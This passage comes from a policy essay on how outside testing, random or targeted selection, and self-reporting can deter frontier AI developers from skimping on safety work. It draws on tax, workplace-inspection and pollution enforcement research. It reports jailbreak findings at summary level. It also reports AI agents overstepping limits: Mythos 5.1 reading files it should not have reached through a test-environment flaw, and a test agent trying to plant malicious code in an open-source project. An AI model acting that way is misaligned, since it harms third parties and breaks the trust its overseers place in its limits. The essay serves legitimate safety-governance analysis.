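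UK AISI had similar access. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and building tools to exploit them. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, and OpenAI released the model without waiting for a round in which testers found none.

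The same thing had happened one model earlier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Fixing individual jailbreaks evidently didn't stop testers from finding new ones. But OpenAI later checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so one test can make several later models safer, even if the developer fears no penalty.

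One outside test of Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, came late. SC World reported that UK AISI tested the final launch version and within a few hours got it to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, UK AISI could make the model take several harmful steps in a row, though not complete a long attack. It described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that its cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. That may be a fair summary, but Anthropic released the model with weaknesses that testers had already found.

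Safeguards have improved while outsiders have been testing them, and the testers probably deserve some of the credit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Developers also do a lot of their own testing. Without outside help, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

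These cases are good evidence that some developers act on specific findings. They probably make developers look better than a full record would, since developers wrote most of the accounts and had little reason to mention findings they ignored. The cases also come mainly from two companies that chose to give outside testers access.

### Are developers less careful where nobody checks?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on safety. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end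 of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights, and some of the sixteen hardly develop models at all. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so the low average is a poor guide to the leading developers. Nobody monitored any of the sixteen, so the scores can't be used to work out what monitoring would have changed.

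Several safety reports came late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. The companies may have done the tests on time, but outsiders could not tell until the reports appeared. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish such a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so they could now be fined for a similar delay.

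Short testing periods have also caused concern. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. There has been no clear trend since. The private testers of GPT-5.6 had more than a month, while UK AISI had to hurry its tests of Fable 5. The longer period may be partly due to the American government, which delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Competition could explain the short periods just as well as a low risk of being caught could.

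*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, provides more suggestive evidence from a single model. The model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests, where companies had invested in protection, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers would produce this gap if they concentrated on whatever evaluators test, but also if they protected most carefully against the dangers they considered worst.

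### How could researchers measure the effect of testing?

None of this evidence isolates the effect of testing frequency on a developer's safety work. To do that, researchers would have to compare releases that a developer expected to be tested with similar releases that it did not. They could count the staff hours and computing time that went into safety before any outside testing. Without those figures, they could give both groups of models the same test after release and compare how many faults remained.

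The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. If the threat of enforcement matters, developers that sell in the EU should have increased their safety work around that date by more than developers that don't. But few frontier developers stay out of the EU, and developers had all known the date since 2024 and could prepare early. The Commission also gained the power to demand access and the power to impose fines on the same day, so a study of that date could not separate the effect of a higher *a* from that of a higher *S*.

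The interruption of British testing in September 2026 may be a more useful example. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. It was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The White House then asked for new models to be withheld from UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists three releases of 22 September that the request seems to have covered: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

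If UK AISI did miss all of these, researchers can compare tested and untested models from the same developers, only months apart. The request also seems to have been political rather than based on how safe each model looked, which makes the comparison fairer. The comparison could show whether UK AISI's findings make models safer, but hardly whether expecting a test makes developers more careful, because they had probably finished most of their safety work before they knew that the British test would not happen.

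Mythos 5.1 missed the British test but still received some outside scrutiny. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

The first available numbers show how easily such a comparison could mislead. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. These results make Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI had not tested, look safer than Mythos 5, though Anthropic warned that the simulations don't predict real-world behaviour. A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic may have improved the new model partly in response to those findings, in which case Mythos 5.1 can't serve as an example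 of a model that testing never influenced.

A better experiment would tell developers, before they began the safety work, which models the evaluator would not test. Few governments would want to run it with models that might help someone build a weapon.

### Do the tax results carry over to AI developers?

AI developers probably respond to testing in the same direction as taxpayers respond to audits, since large American corporations also paid more tax when audits became more likely. The size of the effect may be very different, because an evaluator deals with a handful of companies under rules that hardly resemble tax law.

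Testing deters AI developers more because there are so few of them. An evaluator that tests about fifteen models a year, as UK AISI has done, can reach most of the flagship releases of half a dozen developers, whereas no tax authority can audit most of its taxpayers. But the developers' size weakens deterrence. A fine that would ruin a builder of village roads means little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a government that depends on a developer's models may hesitate to block them. A few tests can still be a strong deterrent if the penalty grows with the company, as the EU's maximum fine does.

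Repeated dealings also help deterrence on the whole. Unlike an inspector who may never see the same plumber again, an evaluator meets the same developer several times a year and can ask harder questions of one that misled it. Testers also improve with practice. OpenAI works with the same private groups over many launches because they get to know its rules and safeguards, and this familiarity should raise *d*. But testers who want to be invited back may be reluctant to annoy the developer.

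That risk exists because access is voluntary, which weakens deterrence more than anything else on this list. A taxpayer can't lawfully refuse an audit. A developer can refuse UK AISI, and it then loses only what the refusal costs it in bad publicity and strained relations. Call that cost *R*. In the invented example, a developer that has skimped and then faces a test expects to lose *d* × *S*, or $40 million, so it will refuse the test if *R* is lower than that. If *a* is now the chance that the evaluator asks for a model, the compliance rule becomes

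*a* × min(*d* × *S*, *R*) ≥ *g*,

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. If refusing costs $30 million, the evaluator has to ask for 16 of the 24 releases instead of twelve. If refusing costs $15 million, less than the $20 million gain, the developer will skimp even if the evaluator asks for every model.

Developers can have respectable reasons to refuse outside testing, so refusing harms them less than it would if only careless developers did it and everyone took it as an admission. The White House gave them one such reason in September 2026, and safety can be another. IT Brief UK reported that Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests, and UK AISI halted related ones, after an AI agent in a UK AISI test tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Britain has its access back, but its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence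 of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

Unclear standards also weaken deterrence. Tax law defines what a person owes, but no agreed rule defines how hard a model must be to jailbreak. In one of OpenAI's tests, the main GPT-5.6 model responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biological requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it also refused fewer harmless questions about biology. That could be a sensible trade or a shortfall, and evaluators have no standard for deciding which. The White House commitments were similarly so vague that Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria. Without a clear failure there is little to punish, so *S* shrinks. Vague rules can push a firm to do more than it needs to, but only if it fears a severe penalty.

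Testing could deter AI developers more than audits deter taxpayers, because tax affairs are usually confidential, while bad test results in the news can damage a developer's reputation with customers and staff. So far this effect is probably small. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it tested, so customers can't tell from news of another weakness which developer was careless. They would learn more from comparable results, such as the hours experts needed to break each model, but these are hard to produce. UK AISI warned that its Fable 5 results did not measure the model's robustness relative to others, because the testers had been adapting their methods to a new kind of task.

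Finally, a tax authority that discovers evasion years later can still collect the money with interest. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, though experts disagree about how likely this is. A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, so fines deter too little when the possible harm is greatest. Less cheating is also acceptable when the harm is irreversible. People who filed returns in Minnesota were already paying about 93% of what they owed, which is a good result for a tax authority. If developers did the safety work on 93% of the 24 invented releases, nearly two a year would still reach the public without it.

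### Would developers be careful anyway?

Some people think that developers already have enough reason to be careful, because a disaster could bring lawsuits, lost customers, resignations and harsh new laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI access that no law required, and Anthropic disclosed the incident with Mythos 5.1 even though it rated the severity as low. On this view, skimping would hurt a developer more than it helped even if there were no evaluators, so *g* in the compliance rule would be zero or negative and no threat would be necessary.

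The main weakness of this view is that a developer bears only part of the harm its model could do, so it has more reason to prevent losses to itself than much larger losses to strangers. A close race also raises *g*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that letting companies check their own work has a poor record in other industries. They also point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside tests that use confidential information, so developers have partly shaped any good record of cooperation themselves.

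Well-intentioned developers can also miss faults. OpenAI ran a very large automated search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards, yet UK AISI broke them within hours, helped by being able to see how they worked. The result is a strong reason to test careful developers, but not a reason to threaten them with penalties.

The optimists may be right about the developers that cooperate most today. Their view is much less convincing for a newcomer that has never let a tester in, or for a cooperative company that starts to run out of money. Outsiders can't observe *g*, so an evaluator has to choose between the risk of trusting a careless developer and finding out only after a dangerous release, and the risk of wasting tests on developers that don't need deterring. In the invented example, going from six tests a year to the twelve that deterrence requires would cost $6 million.

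## Should a small evaluator choose models at random or by risk?

An evaluator that can't raise the extra $6 million has to decide which six of the 24 releases to test. It could choose them by lottery (random testing), or pick the models that look most dangerous or come from developers with a poor record (targeted testing). Inspectors of workplaces and factories have tried both, and their results favour using risk to choose a group and then a lottery to choose whom to inspect within it.

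### What a lottery adds

Targeting finds more faults per test. Suppose developers in the invented example skimp on six of the 24 releases. Six random tests would reach 1.5 of those six releases on average and expose 0.6. If the evaluator can guess well enough that half of its picks are among those six, its tests would reach three and expose 1.2 on average, twice as many for the same money.

But a developer that can work out how the evaluator picks models also knows which of its own models won't be tested. For example, the early-access scheme in the June 2026 executive order covers only models that score high enough on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. The threshold is secret, so a developer can't aim just below it, but a developer whose model is poor at hacking knows the scheme won't cover it. An evaluator that tests only suspicious models also never learns whether the untested ones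 are sound, even if it finds faults in half of those it tests.

In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png gave another reason to choose at random. They studied a tax authority that can commit to an audit policy, and showed that the best policy generally audits at random, because an audit that is certain to happen deters more than it needs to. In the invented example, a developer that is sure of a test expects to gain $20 million by skimping and lose $40 million. The evaluator could test only half of such releases, still keep the developer careful, and use the saved tests elsewhere. In Mookherjee and Png's model, the odds of an audit depend on what the taxpayer reports, so audits can be random without being equally likely for everyone.

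Random checks can also improve later targeting. Since the 1960s, with a long break in the 1990s, the IRS has audited random samples of tax returns in great detail and used the results to build the formula that scores ordinary returns for audit. Records of ordinary audits are a poor substitute. *Randomized Tax Enforcement Messages* (Pomeranz, Marshall and Castellon, 2014) explains that the firms auditors chose in the past differ from the firms they left alone, so comparing the two can give a false picture of who is risky. Random audits avoid this problem but are expensive, so the paper suggests sending warning letters to random taxpayers and aiming audits at the kinds of taxpayer who respond most. It illustrates the method with an experiment among 445,000 firms in Chile.

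An AI evaluator can't copy this because half a dozen developers with 24 releases a year would not provide enough cases to train a formula, no matter how the evaluator chose them.

### Random inspections of workplaces

From 1996 to 2006 Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to Congress, describes a study in which Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had no such inspection. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries per year after inspection, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

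The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so a firm can seem to become more dangerous just because it records more of its injuries.

Levine was a little generous in calling the design the "gold standard" for evaluation. The Department of Labor's review of the study rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves, and inspectors had some freedom to skip firms the draw had selected. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, so inspections probably explain at least part of the difference.

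Federal OSHA later used a cleaner form of random selection. Each year it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, about 3,500 on its main list and 7,000 on a reserve list. If a local office had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on its list, software chose which ones to inspect at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% fall.

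Because OSHA had used a lottery, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) could also estimate, in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, how many more injuries better targeting could have prevented. OSHA had built its lists from injury rates that were two years old. The researchers used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries in future and which would improve most after an inspection. Inspecting the workplaces likely to improve most could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's approach did, and inspecting those with the most expected injuries could have prevented nearly as many. They estimated that better targeting could have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. These estimates come from past data, and no inspectors have yet worked from such a list.

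For an AI evaluator, the distinction between how dangerous a model is and how much a test would improve it may matter more than the machine learning. The year's most capable model may come from a developer that has already done nearly everything a tester would ask for, while a weaker model from a newcomer with two safety staff might improve far more after a test.

### Where targeting goes wrong

A target list can also be out of date or incomplete. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012) found that OSHA's inspections had missed some of the workplaces with the most serious injuries. The inspections it examined, from August 2010 to September 2011, relied on injury figures from 2008. An old injury rate may still describe a sawmill fairly well, but few people still use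 an AI model that was tested two years ago.

A list based on firms' own figures also gives them a reason to under-report, so OSHA picked some workplaces at random from those that had reported low injury rates. *OSHA Targets Inspections* (Government Executive, 2007) reports that OSHA planned to add about 100 of these in 2007 to the 4,150 workplaces it had picked for their high rates. *Are You on OSHA's Hit List* (ISHN) reports that it had added 200 in an earlier year. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces adjusted their figures to stay just below the cutoff for OSHA's lists, but the cutoff was hard to aim for because it usually changed from year to year.

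They also looked for general deterrence and found none. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than workplaces just below it. But among workplaces that inspectors never reached, the two groups later had equally many injuries. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so their managers had little reason to take more care. An evaluator that kept its list of high-risk developers secret could likewise expect no deterrence among the developers it did not test.

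### Doubling inspections in India

In the Indian state of Gujarat, extra inspections assigned at random raised polluting plants' compliance only slightly, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for the extra inspections, so officials could not choose where they went. The 481 plants had more than twice as many inspections as the other 479. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of the 481 was certain of an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

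The regulator was already choosing its inspections shrewdly. Left to itself, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that the experiment's extra inspections didn't turn up more of the worst polluters, which were typically the only ones the regulator penalised. In terms of the compliance rule, the experiment raised *a* mostly for plants whose *S* was close to zero. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator led to three times more pollution control than the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had rather poor information about how much each plant polluted.

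The California inspections seem to have worked better partly because the lottery covered only dangerous industries, where an inspector was likely to find something worth fixing. A lottery among all AI releases would waste many tests on small updates and models that can do little harm.

It's less clear that AI evaluators should have as much freedom to choose as Gujarat's officials. An inspector can get to know a factory over many visits, while every frontier model is partly new. On the other hand, an evaluator has only a few companies to get to know. Political pressure is a better argument for a lottery. J-PAL notes that officials with discretion may be tempted to follow personal goals. The American testing centre answers to an administration that reportedly dislikes one of the main developers, and it could more easily defend testing that developer's model if a lottery had picked it.

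### Watching the developers with a bad record

In 1988 Winston Harrington described a way to target scarce inspections. He wanted to explain why many American firms obeyed environmental rules even though regulators seldom punished violations and the fines were small. In his model the regulator sorts firms by their past behaviour and rarely inspects those in good standing. If it catches one violating the rules, it moves that firm to a watch list, with more inspections and higher fines. A watched firm can return to good standing once an inspector finds it complying.

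A developer on the watch list therefore complies partly to avoid a fine and partly to get off the list. Suppose the invented evaluator tests 40% of watched developers' releases. Skimping on safety work for one release costs the developer an average of 0.4 × 0.4 × $100 million, or $16 million, which is $4 million less than it gains. If the developer also values a return to good standing at $25 million, the risk of losing that return adds 0.4 × 0.4 × $25 million, or $4 million. The average loss now equals the $20 million gain, which gives the developer enough reason to do the safety work even though the evaluator tests fewer than half of its releases.

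The drawback is that developers may value good standing mainly because they can skimp with little risk while they have it. In Harrington's model, firms may comply while regulators watch them, then break the rules again.

The watch list deters skimping better if being on it is costly even for a developer that behaves well. Suppose longer tests delay a watched developer's next few releases and cost it $100 million in total. A developer in good standing would then lose $200 million if a test caught it skimping, and the necessary testing rate falls to 20 / (0.4 × 200) = 0.25. Six tests a year would be enough to deter skimping on all 24 releases, as long as the watch list stayed almost empty and used hardly any tests.

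*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), however, had participants move between two such groups in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for the behaviour that puzzled Harrington, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An evaluator without legal powers might make a similar bargain, tolerating a developer's minor faults to keep access to its next model.

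If an AI evaluator listed developers for weaknesses found in testing, the list would soon include everyone, because UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it tested. It would also punish the developers that gave testers the deepest access. Skipping promised safety work, or submitting a different model from the one on sale, would be a better reason to list a developer. A newcomer has no record, and could start on the list until it had passed a test or two.

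### Concentrating on an announced group

An evaluator can also concentrate its tests without any record to go on. Eeckhout and colleagues illustrate this with a town of 100 people. Half of them would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend. Suppose instead that half the town has brown eyes and half has blue, and that eye colour has nothing to do with crime. If the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person, only the 25 blue-eyed potential criminals offend.

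The method works only if people know in advance which group they belong to, the police keep to the plan, and nobody can switch groups. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police trying to minimise crime never need more than two groups, however the temptation to commit crime varies across the population. Sometimes one group is best, which means spreading checks evenly across everyone.

They tested the idea on radar checks that police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announced in advance. The checks rotated between roads with no apparent regard to where people sped most, so they could compare drivers on announced and unannounced stretches. They estimated that the lives saved by additional checks were worth about as much as the checks cost.

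If the invented evaluator draws its six tests from an announced group of twelve releases, *a* is 0.5 for those releases, which is enough to deter skimping. For the other twelve, *a* is zero, so developers skimp on them, as they would if the evaluator spread its tests evenly.

The twelve unannounced releases could still end up worse than before. A developer with releases in both groups may move its safety staff to the ones that face a test. Outside testers also won't find faults in the unannounced models, including ones the developer would have been glad to fix. The evaluator should therefore announce the twelve releases on which carelessness would do the most harm, so choosing the group is itself a form of targeting.

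If an evaluator chooses models from a higher-risk group, developers may be able to keep their models out of it. For example, if the group is defined as "new flagship models", a developer can call its next model an update. Membership should instead depend on something harder to relabel, such as the computing power used to train the model or its score on tests of dangerous abilities.

### How many checks does it take to find a failure?

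In principle, random testing also measures how often developers fall short. With so few frontier models, the measurement would be very poor. If a share *f* of all releases would fail a test, the chance that *n* random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) calculated how many audits this requires for several failure rates. The table gives their figures and adds a 95% column calculated from the same formula.

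| Share that would fail | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

If 5% of releases would fail, the evaluator needs 59 random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. That is more than twice the number of releases in the hypothetical year. The formula also assumes that a test never misses a failure. If tests catch only 40% of failures, the evaluator needs 149 tests.

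The formula slightly overstates the problem for a small, fixed pool, because the evaluator won't draw the same release twice. But if exactly one of 24 releases is bad, the evaluator still has to test 23 of them to have at least a 95% chance of including it. Clean results are not very reassuring either. If eight of the 24 releases are bad and the evaluator tests six at random with a flawless test, there is a 6% chance that all six pass.

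Random sampling is more useful when the evaluator samples something more plentiful than releases. Bodkin and colleagues suggest sampling the research inside an AI company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin's group worries that staff no longer understand what they approve. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the way the company trains its models. The people responsible must then explain it without AI's help. If they can't, the company must hold back any release that depends on it until they can.

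A large developer produces far more such pieces of work than models. If staff don't properly understand 25% of them, 17 random audits each quarter have a 99% chance of revealing the problem. Rarer failures take many more audits, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors look for warning signs, such as code that nobody seems to have reviewed. Auditors would still have to do some audits chosen at random or by sampling across departments, however safe the work looked. This is only a proposal so far, and its arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, whereas one overworked team could produce a cluster of them.

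An outside evaluator could sample model versions or risk areas. Suppose there are 24 releases, a full test covers four risk areas, such as biology and hacking, and a developer has neglected one area in one release. The evaluator could fully test six releases chosen at random or, for roughly the same work, test all 24 in one randomly chosen area each. Either way, it has a one-in-four chance of testing the neglected area, but the second approach gives every release some outside scrutiny. In practice, the narrow tests would take more work in total, because testers have to arrange access to each model and learn how it works, however little of it they test.

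Sampling in proportion to ordinary use would miss the rarest dangers. Very few conversations with a chatbot are about nerve agents, for example. deVadoss calculates that getting reliable evidence about a use that makes up 1% of the total takes a sample a hundred times larger than sampling that use alone. To get 59 relevant conversations, an auditor would have to draw about 5,900. The auditor would need far fewer conversations by first deciding how many checks each risk area needs and then choosing at random within it. Precise results in some areas don't make up for leaving another untested.

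### Combining the two

With six tests, the hypothetical evaluator could announce a group of ten high-risk releases, test five of them at random, and draw its sixth test from the other fourteen releases. The chance of a test within the group, *a*, is still 0.5, so developers do the safety work on those ten releases, compared with twelve before. Each of the other releases has a one-in-fourteen chance of being tested. That costs a developer that skimps about $3 million on average, which is too little to deter it.

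The evaluator therefore gives up careful work on two releases to find out whether it is overlooking something. One random test a year is too few to estimate a failure rate, but finding a serious fault in a model that had looked harmless would be a good reason to redraw the group. OSHA gave up far less for the same protection in 2007, when random picks made up about 2% of the workplaces it selected. An evaluator that can't spare a sixth of its tests could run the random test every second or third year.

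The evaluator has to announce the group before developers start their safety work, and keep testing even when it expects to find nothing. If developers can refuse a test assigned by the lottery, refusing must cost them at least $40 million, the amount they expect to lose if they skimp on safety work and are then tested. UK AISI can't impose that cost, so it would need developers to agree to the lottery in advance.

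The right mixture also depends on capacity. With twelve tests, the hypothetical evaluator could extend the lottery to all 24 releases and still keep *a* at 0.5. It could use any tests beyond those twelve wherever it expected to find the most faults, because the lottery alone would deter skimping.

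## When does a developer report its own safety failures?

An evaluator could use its few tests better if developers told it about their own failures. A developer usually learns of a failure before any outsider does, and it may know of some that no outside test would find. Many laws therefore encourage or require self-reports, in which a firm discloses its own failure or violation to an authority. A firm's decision to self-report depends largely on what it expects to happen if it stays silent.

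### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reports to Becker's model of punishment. In their version, a firm that has broken a rule can report it, pay a known amount and avoid an audit. If it stays silent, it may pay nothing or it may pay the full sanction. Let *k* be everything that a report costs the firm, including any fine, delay and bad publicity. The firm reports if

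*k* ≤ *a* × *d* × *S*.

In the invented example, if the evaluator tests half of all releases, a developer that skimped and stays silent loses $20 million on average (0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million). It has a financial reason to report only if reporting costs less than that. If the evaluator tests only one release in twenty, the average loss from staying silent falls to $2 million. A large developer could lose more than that from a day of bad headlines after reporting, even without a fine.

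An authority could make reports cheaper, but a developer that pays $2 million for a report still keeps $18 million of its gain from skimping. To deter skimping, a report has to cost at least as much as the developer gained. Both conditions hold only if

*g* ≤ *k* ≤ *a* × *d* × *S*,

and no value of *k* can satisfy this unless *a* × *d* × *S* is at least *g*, which is the compliance rule again. An evaluator that tests too rarely to deter skimping can therefore get developers to report it only by letting them profit from it. Self-reporting depends on testing and can't replace it.

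Self-reporting can, however, reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose developers skimp on six of the 24 hypothetical releases and report all six. The evaluator can then test half of the other 18, which takes nine tests instead of twelve and saves $3 million. But it has to commit to those nine tests, even though they should find no unreported skimping.

Arun Malik's 1993 model, which Heyes (2000) summarises in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, accounts for inaccurate audits and the cost of punishing firms. In the model, self-reporting lets the authority audit less often but requires it to punish more often, because more violations come to light. Whether self-reporting is worthwhile depends on how much audits and punishments cost. It probably is worthwhile for AI because skilled testers are scarce, unless developers contest every fine in court.

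A second complication is that self-reporting can lead a regulator that weighs all costs and benefits to audit less and accept worse compliance. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) finds that this happens in industries with few firms if auditing a large firm costs no more than auditing a small one. The result reverses if larger firms cost more to audit, but testing an AI model costs roughly the same whatever the size of its developer. In both cases, compliance falls only because the regulator chooses to audit less, so a government could avoid the problem by keeping its testing rate up.

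### Reports that allow early repair

Some failures keep doing damage until somebody fixes them. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) points out that firms that report a violation always clean it up, while firms that hide one do so only if an authority catches them. If an AI agent has broken into another company's systems, that company can't fix the vulnerability until it knows about it. An early report may then be worth far more than the test it makes unnecessary.

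Innes also showed that a government can raise the penalty for concealment at little cost, because firms that report never pay it. In the invented example, doubling that penalty would again let the evaluator halve its testing, and developers would still be willing to pay $20 million to report.

Raising the penalty for the failure itself can discourage firms from reporting it. Heyes describes a 1999 model by John Livernois and Chris McKenna in which pollution control equipment sometimes breaks down and the firm decides whether to admit it. If the fine for an admitted breakdown is too high, firms keep quiet and leave the equipment broken. An authority that wants prompt repairs therefore has to fine hidden breakdowns much more heavily than reported ones.

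A firm can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, even if the discount for reporting is well designed. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A reporting duty can make this worse by tempting developers not to read their agents' logs, because a developer that finds no failures has none to report. Regulators can reduce this temptation by requiring developers to monitor their systems as well as report what they find.

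### Polluters that turned themselves in

The EPA has tested these ideas since 1995 through its Audit Policy. The agency reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine if a firm finds its own violation, discloses it promptly and corrects it. It can still take back whatever the firm saved by breaking the rule. In the terms used above, the policy makes *k* small but is meant to keep it at or above *g*.

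*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both results fit the rule, since recent enforcement makes silence seem riskier and immunity makes reporting less risky. But regulators don't inspect at random, and the facilities they target may have more to disclose.

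The violations that firms reported themselves were relatively minor compared with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and they more often involved paperwork than emissions. AI developers might likewise report late documents and small bugs but keep quiet about serious lapses, especially if each report earned them some goodwill.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted their attention to other firms, apparently with good reason. In a 2008 draft, however, they had found clear evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean past records. A self-report from a firm with a long history of violations is therefore weak grounds for inspecting it less.

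The firms in these studies volunteered, so the policy may have attracted firms that were already improving. Leniency can also have a harmful effect that a study of volunteers would miss. Stafford modelled firms that break rules both by accident and on purpose in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*. In the model, promising firms lighter future enforcement led them to look for, repair and disclose more of their accidental violations, but under some conditions they put less effort into avoiding deliberate ones.

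Later work by Short and Toffel suggests that firms keep their promises to police themselves mainly when they know someone is watching. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that surveillance mattered more than threats. That would favour frequent light checks over one stern warning for developers that have reported a failure.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

In American aviation, people can report safety mistakes with little risk of punishment, and they have filed more than two million reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, which removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

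A pilot gains nothing by misreading an altitude, so *g* is near zero and the authority can let *k* fall to zero too without encouraging the mistake. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, where leniency could weaken deterrence or leave victims without redress. An AI developer that skimps to launch early is closer to an airline that skips maintenance to save money than to a pilot who misreads an instrument.

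But AI developers also make honest mistakes, and others could learn from them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents from a voluntary, anonymised database, which NIST would run and model on NASA's. Anonymity would be difficult to preserve, because readers could often guess which of half a dozen frontier developers had sent a report, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands.

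### What developers have to report

Since January 2026 California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

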